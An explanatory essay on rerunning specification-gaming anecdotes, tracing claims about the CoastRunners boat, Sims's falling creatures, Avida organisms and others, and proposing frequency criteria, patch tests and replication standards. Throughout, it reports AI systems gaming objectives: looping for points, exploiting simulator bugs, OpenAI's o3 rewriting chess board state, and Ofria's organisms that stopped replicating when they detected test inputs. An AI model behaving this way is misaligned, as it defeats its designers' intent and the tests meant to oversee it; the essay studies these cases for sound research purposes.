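# Turning a specification-gaming anecdote into a measurable criterion for a rerun

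## What an anecdote reports and what a rerun needs

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an AI system's stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. The best-known cases come from games and simulated robots. A boat in the racing game CoastRunners kept circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the course. Simulated creatures that Karl Sims bred for speed in 1994 grew tall and fell over. An agent playing the arcade game Q*bert scored almost a million points by exploiting a bug. Researchers mostly retell such cases in a sentence or two, usually without saying how many times the experimenters tried or with what settings.

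To find out how reliable an anecdote is, a researcher has to rerun the experiment, which means trying again to produce the reported behaviour in the original environment or a rebuilt one. The researcher needs a rule for recognising that behaviour before writing any code, but the anecdote seldom contains one.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain the idea with a Lego task in *Specification gaming*, a post on the website of the AI company DeepMind. A robot arm had to put a red block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over, which raised that face without any stacking. An exploit is a particular way of gaming a particular objective, such as flipping the block to earn this reward.

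Many surprising solutions are not exploits. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which startled human experts and proved pivotal. They admit that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. A rerun can avoid this problem by using a criterion that a program can check, and it needs one as plain as whether the red block ended upside down on the table. People may still disagree about whether flipping the block is cheating or ingenuity.

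### Objectives, training runs and rollouts

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores what happens as a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total score. An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates. It scores each one with a fitness function, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) give the example of an engineer who wants a stable gait for a legged robot and measures how far each robot walks before it falls. The algorithm breeds from the robots that travelled farthest. It will favor any other behavior that produces as much distance, because it has access only to the distance and not to the engineer's idea of a gait.

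A training run is one complete optimisation, by learning or by evolution. Chance affects every stage of it, through the starting population or network, the mutations and the agent's trial moves. The seed is the number that fixes all these random choices, and two runs that differ only in the seed can end in quite different behaviour. The configuration is everything else the experimenter sets: the algorithm, its hyperparameters (adjustable numbers such as a mutation rate), the version of the environment and the length of training. A rollout is one recorded episode of the resulting agent acting in its environment. A single training run can supply thousands of rollouts, but they all record the same agent and so reflect only one seed.

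Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) stated their configuration properly in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*. They bred self-copying computer programs on a platform called Avida, and they reported a population of at most 3,600, a length of 250,000 updates (Avida's unit of time), an ancestor of 100 instructions and a mutation rate of 0.085 per genome. They ran 50 populations, each equivalent to one training run, and one of these runs later became an anecdote.

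### How researchers collected the stories

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and printed 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. All the co-authors of a chosen submission became co-authors of the paper, so the accounts are first-hand. Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked, and the final version appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Before then, researchers had fixed the bugs, moved on, and shared such stories by word of mouth or as comic relief in talks. The stories seldom fit a scientific paper because surprise is subjective, the odd behaviour usually had nothing to do with the research question, and authors by convention report only the experiments that worked in the end.

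DeepMind's post drew on a longer list. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples in April 2020, merged from existing lists and submissions. A later copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has columns for a title, a description, a video or image, the authors, the original source and the person or list that passed the example on, but none for the number of runs. Many rows credit Lehman and colleagues' collection, so the two overlap a good deal, and a story's appearance in both is not independent confirmation.

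A one-sentence description can leave even the objective unclear. In DeepMind's post, the Lego agent's reward is the height of the block's bottom face. In the spreadsheet, the agent earns reward for getting that face above a threshold. Read literally, these are two different reward functions, and someone rebuilding the environment would have to choose between them or consult the 2017 paper on which both descriptions are based.

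Collecting anecdotes this way reliably records that a behaviour occurred, but not how many experiments were run in total. The organisers asked for surprises, so a researcher who ran a similar experiment forty times and saw nothing odd had nothing to send in. The organisers then picked a "greatest hits" selection from the submissions, so the ratio of 32 to 90 reflects their editing and can't show how often evolved creatures cheat. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the diversity and abundance of the stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may well be true, but it gives no rate for any single exploit, and neither would the follow-up they propose, a survey of how often practitioners experience surprise.

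Some anecdotes include a word for how often the behavior appeared. Creatures that Peter Krcah bred for jumping "occasionally" evolved into tall, motionless towers, and robots in the video game NERO "consistently" evolved a wiggle that carried them up walls. Neither word can be converted into a number. The clearest figure in the collection is for EQU, a logic function whose evolution Richard Lenski and colleagues were studying in Avida. It appeared in about half of the replicate populations. EQU is not an exploit, and the figure exists because Lenski's team had set out to run replicates.

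The Avida anecdote from Grabowski's experiment shows how much detail a retelling can lose. The organisms gained energy by following a trail of nutrients and lost some by stepping off it, and they could detect the end of the trail only by stepping past it. Lehman and colleagues write that in one run an organism evolved a step counter, stopped exactly at the trail's end, and so reached a perfect score. They class this as a legitimate solution rather than an exploit, but retellings of exploits can lose the same kinds of detail. Grabowski and colleagues had reported that the behaviour appeared in one population out of 50 and was messier than in the retelling. The organism relied on step-counting only on trails that turned right, where it turned round and walked back along its own path before stopping. On left-turning trails it stepped one cell off the end, as Grabowski's team had expected and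 had seen in other populations. A test that required an organism to stop exactly at the end of the trail would therefore reject this one.

### A flying robot in 2026

*EC surprising us again* (2026), a March post on a University of Tsukuba laboratory's website, is a recent anecdote of this kind (EC stands for evolutionary computation). A supervisor asked a student working on soft robots to do a warm-up exercise with a standard genetic algorithm, a common kind of evolutionary algorithm. The student sent back a graph of the best fitness in each generation, which started low, rose and levelled off, as expected. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best individual, which showed the robot flying away. The algorithm had exploited a bug in the physics simulation.

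The post works as a warning against trusting scores alone, but it contains little that a rerun could use. The text doesn't give the number of runs, the seed, the settings or a description of the bug, and the video shows the best individual of what may have been the only run. If another laboratory evolved soft robots and one of them crossed the floor in long hops, off the ground for a second at a time, nobody could tell from the post whether that was the same exploit.

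Somebody has to look at what the robot did. A high score cannot serve as the criterion, because this run's fitness curve looked the same as that of a run that had gone well.

### The case against anecdote

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the general case against anecdotal evidence. It criticises research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system, and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe famously signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers at the time noted down what impressed them and did not ask how often such combinations would turn up by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He went through the videos and found that the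 trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it, and that Nim's celebrated 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated pleas for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see two of the same habits in work on scheming. Researchers pick striking examples out of large records, and they rely on a "know-it-when-you-see-it" criterion without stating beforehand what would count as scheming.

Even a stated criterion can be too loose. In one study, language models played chess against the engine Stockfish, and the researchers counted even merely unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse the engine. Summerfield and colleagues object that a model that simply plays badly would also meet this definition. They accept that OpenAI's o3 hacked frequently, since it tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, compared with 8% for DeepSeek R1. The chess researchers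 presented their work as a demonstration of specification gaming, so the critique already applies beyond scheming.

The critics accept that an anecdote can illustrate what kinds of behaviour a model can engage in and help readers judge possible harms for themselves. They ask that it come with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances. They compare the problem to judging a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One such call may be a mistake or part of a habit of cheating, and an observer would need to see more calls to know which.

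Not all of this applies to a flying robot. Much of the dispute about scheming is about what a system intends, such as whether it is pretending or merely following instructions, and a report of specification gaming needs no claim about intent. Summerfield and colleagues cite specification gaming as a large existing literature and do not contest it. A single case is also enough for some purposes. For example, an engineer who learns that the simulator lets robots fly will fix the bug, however often it occurs.

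If a story also implies that evolution tends to find the bug, it makes a claim about a rate, and the critique applies in full. An example chosen for being striking cannot support a rate. A rerun also needs to rule out chance, since a tall body will topple whether or not anything has selected it for toppling. The person doing the rerun usually wants one of the two results, as the ape researchers did, and can easily read ambiguous footage as showing that result.

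### When a result can count

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim. A result in line with the claim raises confidence in it, and a contrary result lowers it. Researchers should commit to counting either result as evidence before they know the outcome, because afterwards it is easy to dismiss a failure as a different experiment. If only a success would change anyone's mind, the study tests whether the claim generalises, and Nosek and Errington do not call it a replication.

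A casual rerun of a gaming anecdote often includes too few runs to test it. Suppose someone rebuilds the Avida trail experiment, runs 10 populations and finds no step counter. If step counters evolve in one population in 50, all ten runs will miss them about 82% of the time, so the empty result is only weak evidence against the anecdote.

A rerun can also fail because its settings differ from the original's. Nosek and Errington describe Otto Loewi's frog experiment, which suggested that nerves signal by chemical means. Later attempts, including some of Loewi's own, failed until researchers realised that the season mattered. The original experiment used winter frogs, and the effect is far harder to demonstrate in summer frogs. Software settings can matter in the same way. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took coarser time steps when a body had fewer cells.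 The robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between time steps and drifted along on the energy from the simulator pushing them back out. Cheney's team then patched the simulator by raising the minimum body size and adjusting the time step. If a rerun on the patched version produced no drifting, that would not show whether the original story was true.

Whether a rerun's result can count for or against the story therefore depends on what the person running it writes down, before the first training run, about the behaviour, the labelling, the configuration and the number of runs.

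## Reading the original report for checkable claims

A retold anecdote usually contains several claims, and a rerun may confirm some and contradict others. The researcher therefore goes back to the original report, the earliest first-hand account, and separates its claims. These concern the environment, the objective, the optimiser (the algorithm that trained or evolved the agent), the behaviour, the mechanism that the experimenters propose for it, the score, any comparison with people or other methods, and how often the behaviour occurred.

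The boat story comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, an OpenAI post that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published on 21 December 2016. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress round the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent stayed in an isolated lagoon, steering in a large circle and repeatedly knocking over the same three targets just as they repopulated. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

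### Sorting the claims

Each claim in the table below has one of four marks. "Stated" means the claim is in the post's text. "Video only" means it is in the footage but not in the text. "Inferred" means a reader has to work it out from the post or another document. "Missing" means a reader can't determine whether it is true from either the post or OpenAI's material on the software behind the post.

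| Kind of claim | Content | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, played through OpenAI's Universe software | Stated |
| Environment | The game runs in a web browser | Inferred |
| Environment | Version of the game, choice of course, length of an episode | Missing |
| Objective | The game's own score, which comes from hitting targets | Stated |
| Objective | The agent's reward is the score as a neural network reads it off the screen | Inferred |
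| Optimiser | Reinforcement learning | Stated |
| Optimiser | Algorithm, hyperparameters, length of training, use of human demonstrations | Missing |
| Behaviour | A large circle in an isolated lagoon, with three targets hit repeatedly as they repopulate | Stated |
| Behaviour | Fires, collisions with other boats, travel in the wrong direction | Stated |
| Behaviour | The targets are green | Video only |
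| Behaviour | The boat never crosses the finish line | Inferred |
| Mechanism | The layout of the targets allows a high score without finishing | Stated |
| Score | Higher than anyone can get by completing the course in the normal way | Stated |
| Score | The number of points, for the agent or for anyone else | Missing |
| Comparison | On average 20 percent above human players | Stated |
| Comparison | How many people played, how skilled they were, whether they were racing or collecting points | Missing |
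| Frequency | Number of training runs, share of rollouts that loop | Missing |

The post describes the central behaviour in one sentence, but a rerun could match only part of it. A boat that loops through two targets in open water would match the circling and the repetition but not the place or the number of targets. OpenAI's remark about timing mixes an observation with an explanation. A boat circling at a steady speed will hit each target as it reappears if a lap happens to take as long as a target takes to repopulate. The rerun can record the delay between a target's return and the next hit, and leave open whether the agent has learned to time anything.

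OpenAI wrote that the agent could score highly without having to finish. Most readers will take this to mean that it never finished, and they are probably right, but the report doesn't quite state that. If a rerun's criterion requires the boat to stay short of the finish line, the researcher should record that the requirement rests on an inference.

A detail that appears only in a video comes from a single rollout that somebody chose. The video can show what the behaviour looked like in that rollout, but not whether other rollouts looked the same. This matters little for CoastRunners, because the post describes the loop in words and the video mainly adds the colour of the targets.

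### Mechanism, score and comparison

An explanation for a behaviour needs its own test, because it can be wrong even when the behaviour is real. OpenAI attributes the looping to the layout of the targets. Someone with a rebuilt game could move the three targets apart, retrain the agent and see whether the looping stops.

Some reports describe the mechanism in enough detail for such a test, and others only name it. Robert Feldt, whose case Lehman and colleagues include in their collection, used evolution in 1997 to design a controller that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They created forces so large that the number overflowed, so the simulator sometimes recorded zero force and scored the landing as perfectly gentle. A researcher can check this in a rerun by storing the force in a format that doesn't overflow. For the wall-climbing robots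 in NERO, the collection's only explanation is "a little-known bug in the Torque game engine", which identifies the engine but not the version or what to change.

OpenAI makes two claims about the score. The first is that the agent's average was 20 percent higher than that of some human players. The second is that looping beats the highest score possible from completing the course normally. The first claim can't establish the second, because casual players may score well below that maximum. A researcher could test the second claim by having an expert or a scripted boat complete the course while hitting as many targets as possible.

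The human average is hard to interpret without knowing what the players were trying to do. Clark and Amodei remark, when they discuss learning from demonstrations, that the vast majority of humans would seek to complete the course. If their own players did so, the agent beat people who weren't trying to maximise points. Playing conditions also affect human scores. In a speeded-up version of Pong that OpenAI also ran through Universe, people managed only −11 on a scale from −21 to 21 because the game was so fast. A rerun that finds the lagoon loop but a margin of 5 percent would therefore contradict the comparison with human players but not the claim that the agent loops.

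### Filling gaps from other documents

OpenAI released the Universe software about two weeks before the CoastRunners post. As OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) explains, an agent in this system sees screen pixels and sends keyboard and mouse commands. The release included Atari games and a separate set of a thousand Flash games, which run in a web browser. OpenAI had already applied reinforcement learning to several racing games in the Flash set. The picture at the top of the CoastRunners post shows a web game, so CoastRunners was very probably part of the Flash set.

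This affects the objective. With Atari games, the software could read the score from the program's memory. Flash games stored it in too many different ways, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the digits on the screen and used the result as the agent's reward. The agent playing CoastRunners would then have been maximising the network's reading, which might not always match the game's score. OpenAI said in *Retro Contest* (2018) that it had not managed to get good results from Universe, partly because detecting the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable. Nothing suggests that misread digits caused the boat to circle, but a rebuilt game that passes on the exact score may give its agent a more accurate reward than the original agent had.

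Universe games also ran in real time with fluctuating delays, so even if OpenAI published the original seed, it would not determine everything that happened during training.

Other gaps should stay open, including the optimiser row. OpenAI offers a starter agent on Universe's code page that uses A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but entering A3C would be a guess, since a company's public example need not be what its researchers ran on an internal benchmark. OpenAI also found it useful to train some agents to imitate recorded human play before switching to reinforcement learning, but the CoastRunners post doesn't mention whether this agent started that way. This could matter a good deal, because an agent that begins by copying racers spends its early training on the course, while one that begins by pressing keys at random might reach the lagoon first by accident.

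### What the retellings changed

Most people learn the CoastRunners story second-hand, and some retellings change facts that a criterion would depend on. A developer's preview copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* describes CoastRunners as "a plane racing game" in which the AI "flew circles around an island collecting extra before proceeding". The plane is easy to correct by checking the original. The words "before proceeding" could cause a more serious error, because they suggest that the agent continued the course after circling. OpenAI does not report this, and a criterion that required it would exclude a boat that circled until the episode ended.

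The live AI Incident Database entry refers only to "a videogame" and doesn't mention a plane. Its smaller faults include two different dates for the incident and a machine-assigned label that classifies an internal experiment as post-deployment. The only report it lists is OpenAI's post.

*Case Study*, a 2025 textbook exercise from Broadview Press, keeps the lagoon, the respawning targets and the 20 percent figure, but calls CoastRunners "an Atari boat racing game". A student who wanted to rerun the experiment would look in the wrong collection of games and assume that the agent's reward came straight from the game's memory. The exercise also describes the boat as looping "without ever completing the race", which presents a likely inference about the finish line as fact.

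The most important change appears in DeepMind's post on specification gaming, where Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks, and that this changed the optimal policy to going in circles. A shaping reward is an extra reward that designers add for steps toward a goal, to make the goal easier to learn. The original post has no such addition, because the points for targets were how the game kept score. A Manhattan Institute article also makes them sound like an addition by calling them "extra points".

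This is defensible as an analysis, because the points did work like a badly designed shaping reward for someone who wanted the race finished. But it would mislead a programmer who took it literally as a specification. They might write a reward for finishing and add a bonus for each target. Whether circling yielded more reward than finishing would then depend on the size of the bonus, which the programmer had made up.

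The phrase "optimal policy" is also stronger than OpenAI's claim. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward possible. OpenAI reported that one agent's looping outscored a normal finish, but did not try to show that no other strategy could score higher. The green colour appears in DeepMind's post, which reproduces the clip with a caption about a boat collecting green blocks.

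None of these writers was writing instructions for a rerun, and the moral of the story is the same in every version. But a researcher writing a criterion should trace each fact to its page in the original report and drop or relabel any that isn't there.

### Existence claims and frequency claims

The last row of the table determines what a rerun can test. An existence claim is that a behaviour occurred at least once, while a frequency claim is about how often it occurs across a set of training runs or rollouts. OpenAI's post refers throughout to "the agent" and "our agent", so it makes an existence claim about looping. The words "on average" imply that the team scored more than one episode, but they don't show how many or whether the boat circled in all of them.

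The anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected contain several kinds of wording about frequency, and each kind commits a rerun to something different.

The statement that a step-counting organism appeared in Avida "in one run" is a claim that it happened, with no indication of how often. To test a rate, a rerun also needs the total number of populations, which Grabowski's own paper gives as 50.

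Peter Krcah's experiments on jumping "occasionally" produced tall bodies that stood still. If that word is accurate, a rerun should produce such bodies at a rate above zero but well below that of the usual outcome. If nearly every run ended in a motionless tower, that would contradict the claim, and so would a very long series with none, though a short series with none would show little.

The claim that the NERO robots "consistently" evolved the wiggle that took them up walls is the most strongly worded of the three and the easiest to contradict. If a researcher trained 20 populations of robots in the same version of the game and only two learned to climb, "consistently" would be wrong on any ordinary reading. The rerun needs a version from before the bug was fixed, because the developers fixed it before releasing the game in 2005 and a rerun on the released game would test only the fix.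 The researcher also has to choose a threshold, such as climbing in at least 80 percent of populations, and make clear that the NERO team did not set it.

The unit is just as uncertain. "Consistently" could mean that climbing appeared in almost every population, or that almost every robot climbed once a population had discovered how. The word is clearer in another case from the collection, in which researchers used a simulator called Aevol to evolve organisms that secreted a substance useful to their neighbours but harmful to their own fitness. When the researchers increased the fitness penalty, most populations quickly lost the genes for the substance, but some "consistently" kept them, even when this stage was repeated many times from the same starting population. Here the word refers to repeats from one starting point. We can't tell from it how many independently evolved populations would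 keep the genes, and a rerun that began each time from a fresh population would measure something else.

Finding no occurrences in enough runs is evidence against a frequency claim, but it cannot refute an existence claim. An existence claim is about a run that already happened, so new runs with different results don't contradict it. Adding more runs doesn't solve this, because an existence claim sets no lower limit on *p*, the share of training runs in which the exploit arises. The chance of seeing no exploit in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the exploit arises in one run in a thousand, 300 runs will all miss it about 74% of the time.

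If someone recovered the version of CoastRunners that OpenAI used and found no place where a boat could circle through three targets that reappear, that single inspection would cast serious doubt on the story. A single boat looping in a faithful rebuild would show that the behaviour is possible, but not that OpenAI's agent did it in 2016.

A rerun that tests only the existence claim can therefore support the story but hardly ever count against it, so it falls short of replication as Nosek and Errington define it. For either result to count, the researcher has to add a frequency claim of their own, for example that at least one in ten training runs under a written configuration will end with a boat that loops in the lagoon. If 60 runs then produced no such boat, that would be strong evidence against the added claim, but it would not contradict OpenAI's report of what its agent did. The result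 would also bear on DeepMind's version of the story. If circling is the optimal policy, agents should adopt it more often as the learning algorithm improves, which a researcher can test by running a weak algorithm and a strong one on the same game.

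## Deciding what makes two exploits the same

Before claiming that one training run in ten ends in a particular exploit, a researcher has to decide which behaviours count as that exploit. A rerun rarely reproduces the original behaviour in every detail. An evolved body may have a different shape or fall differently, and the researcher needs a rule for deciding whether that is the reported exploit or a new one.

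### Four levels of sameness

The table below sets out four levels of sameness, from loose to strict, and applies them to Karl Sims's falling creatures.

| Level | What has to match | What would match Sims's fallers | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | A high score with the task not done | Any creature that scores well for speed without walking, crawling or hopping | Accepting a different exploit |
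| Kind of loophole | The type of flaw that yields the score | A creature in any task that profits from the height at which its body starts | Accepting a different exploit, if the description of the type is broad |
| Loophole | The same flaw in the same objective and environment | A creature that gets its ground speed by falling from its starting position, in whatever style | Rejecting the same exploit because the environment differs in some irrelevant way |
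| Movement | The same flaw and the same motion | A tall, rigid body that topples over | Rejecting the same exploit over a detail |

The symptom is the easiest level to check, but it lets in far too many different exploits. Sims also bred creatures to jump, and Lehman and colleagues describe how some of them touched two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Peter Krcah's motionless towers also scored well without really jumping, but they exploited the way he measured height rather than a programming error. If a rerun of Krcah's experiment produced creatures flung up by a collision bug, a symptom-level criterion would count that as a success.

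Whether two loopholes are the same kind depends on how broadly the researcher describes the flaw. Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast, which made errors build up in the simulator's arithmetic and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. "Free energy from the simulator" describes both these swimmers and Nick Cheney's drifting soft robots, while "errors that build up during fast motion" describes only the swimmers. The researcher should write the description down before the rerun, because someone who chooses it afterward can nearly always find one that fits.

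The same kind of loophole can turn up in different tasks. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) shows pairs of creatures competing for control of a cube. A tall creature might have won by toppling onto the cube, so he made taller creatures start further back and let each body settle before the contest. Toppling onto the cube would be the same kind of exploit as the fallers', since both use starting height, but it would still be a different exploit because the fallers used their height to gain speed, not to win a cube.

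For most anecdotes, the loophole is the best level for comparing exploits, because the story is usually about a particular flaw that an agent exploited. But the original environment has often disappeared. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes several projects that rebuilt Sims's system, which had run on a parallel supercomputer, on ordinary PCs, some with off-the-shelf physics engines. Falling over should work in any engine with gravity, so a rebuilt environment can count as the same one for that exploit. The corner-collision bug was in Sims's own code, so a rebuild without it can't test that story.

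The movement level suits an anecdote that is mainly about a movement, such as the wiggle that carried the NERO robots up walls. For other anecdotes, it tends to be too strict. For example, a researcher working from the video of outtakes that Sims released of his creatures' cheats could easily write a criterion that fits one body in one clip but excludes a creature that falls the same way with an extra limb.

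### Fallers and somersaulters

Sims scored each land creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. When a rigid pole topples about its foot, its centre moves sideways by half the pole's length, so a taller body gains more from a single fall. Some of the creatures also somersaulted, which kept them moving forward for longer.

Falling and somersaulting both turn the height of the starting posture into speed, so they are one exploit if exploits are defined by loophole and two if they are defined by movement. Lehman and colleagues present the somersaults as an extension of falling. A rerun that follows their account should count both as the same exploit and record which form each creature used, so that a reader who prefers the stricter definition by movement can recount.

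However, a creature could also somersault under its own power by repeatedly pushing off with its joints, which would be an odd but legitimate way to travel. On video, this might look exactly like the exploit, at least for the first turn or two, but the energy comes from a different source.

### The patch test

A researcher can settle such questions by closing the suspected loophole and seeing whether the agent's advantage disappears. Sims closed the falling loophole by running each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, and only then rewarding motion. After that, a creature can't gain from falling, but one that tumbles by its own effort should still be able to move.

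The test has two versions. The researcher can rescore the existing agent in the patched environment, which shows whether that agent depended on the loophole, or train new agents there, which shows what the objective produces without the loophole. Sims patched the simulation to get walking creatures, so he did the second. Lehman and colleagues don't report how fallers and somersaulters would have scored separately under the fix, although the physics suggests that both would have lost most of their speed.

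Krcah's jumpers are a harder case, because he changed the fitness measure. He first measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally produced the motionless towers. Krcah then measured the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A tower's lowest block stays on the ground, so towers now scored next to nothing.

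Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better, but they still weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Scoring each body by the other measure helps to separate the two cheats. The tower fails on the second measure, but the flipper would probably do well on the first before it moved, because much of its mass starts at the top of a pole. Each measure has a different flaw, and fixing the first did not fix the second. These are therefore two exploits when classified by loophole, but they belong to one broader kind because both use a tall body to get credit for a jump.

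A different patch would make the tower and the flipper look like one exploit. Sims had scored his own jumpers by the height of whichever body part was lowest at the time. A tower scores nothing on this measure because it never leaves the ground, and a flipper scores little more because its head comes down as its foot goes up. Someone who tried only this patch would see it defeat both and might conclude that they were the same exploit. The patch should therefore be the narrowest one that closes the suspected loophole, since a broad patch can remove several unrelated exploits at once.

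### When a patch misleads

If the advantage disappears, the researcher has good evidence that the agent in the rerun needed that loophole. If the advantage survives, the suspected mechanism may still be right, because the agent can find another loophole during retraining.

Charles Ofria ran into this with self-copying digital organisms. He wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so he measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose. He had been using the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their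 replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

Retesting the earlier organisms with random inputs should have shown that the fixed inputs mattered, since those organisms would have replicated at full speed during the test and been caught. Someone who looked only at the retrained population might conclude that the fixed inputs had never mattered. Something similar happened in William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon. The first results put every atom at the same point in space. After physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, the search found new low-energy results that broke another physical law.

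A patch can also change the task for agents that were never cheating. Sims's settling period leaves every creature slumped on the ground, including one that could have walked well from a standing start. The researcher should therefore also test an agent that doesn't use the exploit on both versions, and compare its drop in score with the exploiting agent's. If a creature that moves by falling loses 90 percent of its speed and a walker loses 5 percent, the patch affects something specific to the faller. If both lose 90 percent, the patch has mostly made the task harder.

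Even testing an honest agent may not reveal that the suspect is simply fragile, since some trained agents fail when almost anything around them changes. A dummy patch helps rule this out. The researcher makes a change of similar size that is unrelated to the loophole and checks that the suspect's score holds up.

### Direct and conceptual replication

Other sciences make a similar distinction between direct replication, which repeats the original procedure closely, and conceptual replication, which tests the same question by different methods. Rerunning Sims's experiment with his scoring rule and looking for fallers would be a direct replication, while looking for any simulated robot that benefits from its starting posture would be a conceptual one.

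Nosek and Errington think this distinction is at best irrelevant to what replication is. They require that a negative result count against the original claim, and they argue that many so-called conceptual replications fail this requirement. A loose match fails it too, because a new walking robot that does not exploit its starting height gives no reason to doubt that Sims's creatures did.

They still see a practical reason to stay close to the original procedure when a theory is vague, because doing so reduces uncertainty about which results agree with the earlier claim. Gaming anecdotes have hardly any theory behind them. Nobody can yet predict from a description of an environment how often evolution will find a given loophole in it, so a rerun should keep the original objective and environment where possible.

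Researchers who replicate simulations already use graded standards, which record more detail than a single verdict of "replicated" or "failed". *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* repeated an evolutionary model of competing laboratories, with 50 runs per result as in the original. Its main standard was "relational equivalence", which requires the same relationships between quantities. Four of the original figures met it, and two of those also matched numerically, with final values within 1 percent. A fifth figure did not replicate because the rate at which the simulated laboratories repeated earlier work followed a different course.

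Deciding whether two exploits are the same still requires judgement at every level. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) observed replication projects in psychology and found that doing replications makes researchers reflect on what should count as the same experiment and the same result.

### What a formal definition settles

One might hope that a mathematical definition of reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming in reinforcement learning, would decide these cases. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they call the first formal one. It compares two reward functions, which we can think of as the designer's true aim and the proxy that the agent optimises. Write J<sub>1</sub>(π) for the average total reward that a policy π (a way of acting) earns under one function, and J<sub>2</sub>(π)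 for what it earns under the other. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J<sub>1</sub>(π) < J<sub>1</sub>(π′) and J<sub>2</sub>(π) > J<sub>2</sub>(π′).

In other words, the two functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The owner ranks them the other way round, so this pair of functions is hackable. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom still leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks two choices in the opposite order to the owner, so that pair of functions is unhackable.

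Both of Krcah's fitness measures are hackable, since each ranks a cheat above a modest real jump. But the definition of hackability can't be used to tell whether the cheats are the same, because it only requires that some such pair of policies exist. Sims's speed measure would be hackable whether the policy that exploited it toppled once or somersaulted across the floor.

It also classifies almost every pair of reward functions as hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the reward functions is constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this far too restrictive and want a threshold for how bad the true outcome must be. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition, a proxy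 is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy does worse at the true task than the reference policy. At the symptom level, "task not done" can then mean "worse than a named baseline", but this doesn't help at the stricter levels.

### The boat race, rebuilt

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) rebuilds a known exploit from the boat game CoastRunners as one of several small grid environments for testing safety problems. The boat moves round a ring of eight cells, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. It earns 3 points for entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point per step. The designers want it to complete laps, so a hidden performance score counts clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement over 100 steps.

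The boat can earn as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow as by completing a lap. A lap takes eight steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping back and forth for eight steps enters the same arrow four times and also earns 4 points, but the boat makes no progress round the track.

The gridworld exploit resembles the CoastRunners one in that both games repeatedly reward the same markers, but the similarity ends there. OpenAI's boat scored more by looping than by finishing normally, whereas the gridworld exploit only ties with honest play. The movements are also nearly opposite. Going in circles is the exploit in CoastRunners but the intended task in the gridworld, so a criterion based on the boat's movement would label every honest lap as cheating.

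Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on each environment with 20 seeds and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs. Discarding them was reasonable for showing that standard algorithms maximise the visible reward and do poorly on the hidden one, but an exploit rate calculated from the remaining runs would be biased.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the gridworlds to language models as text, shortened the episodes to 50 steps, and withheld the objective and the reward rule. In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeated the two-cell loop, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

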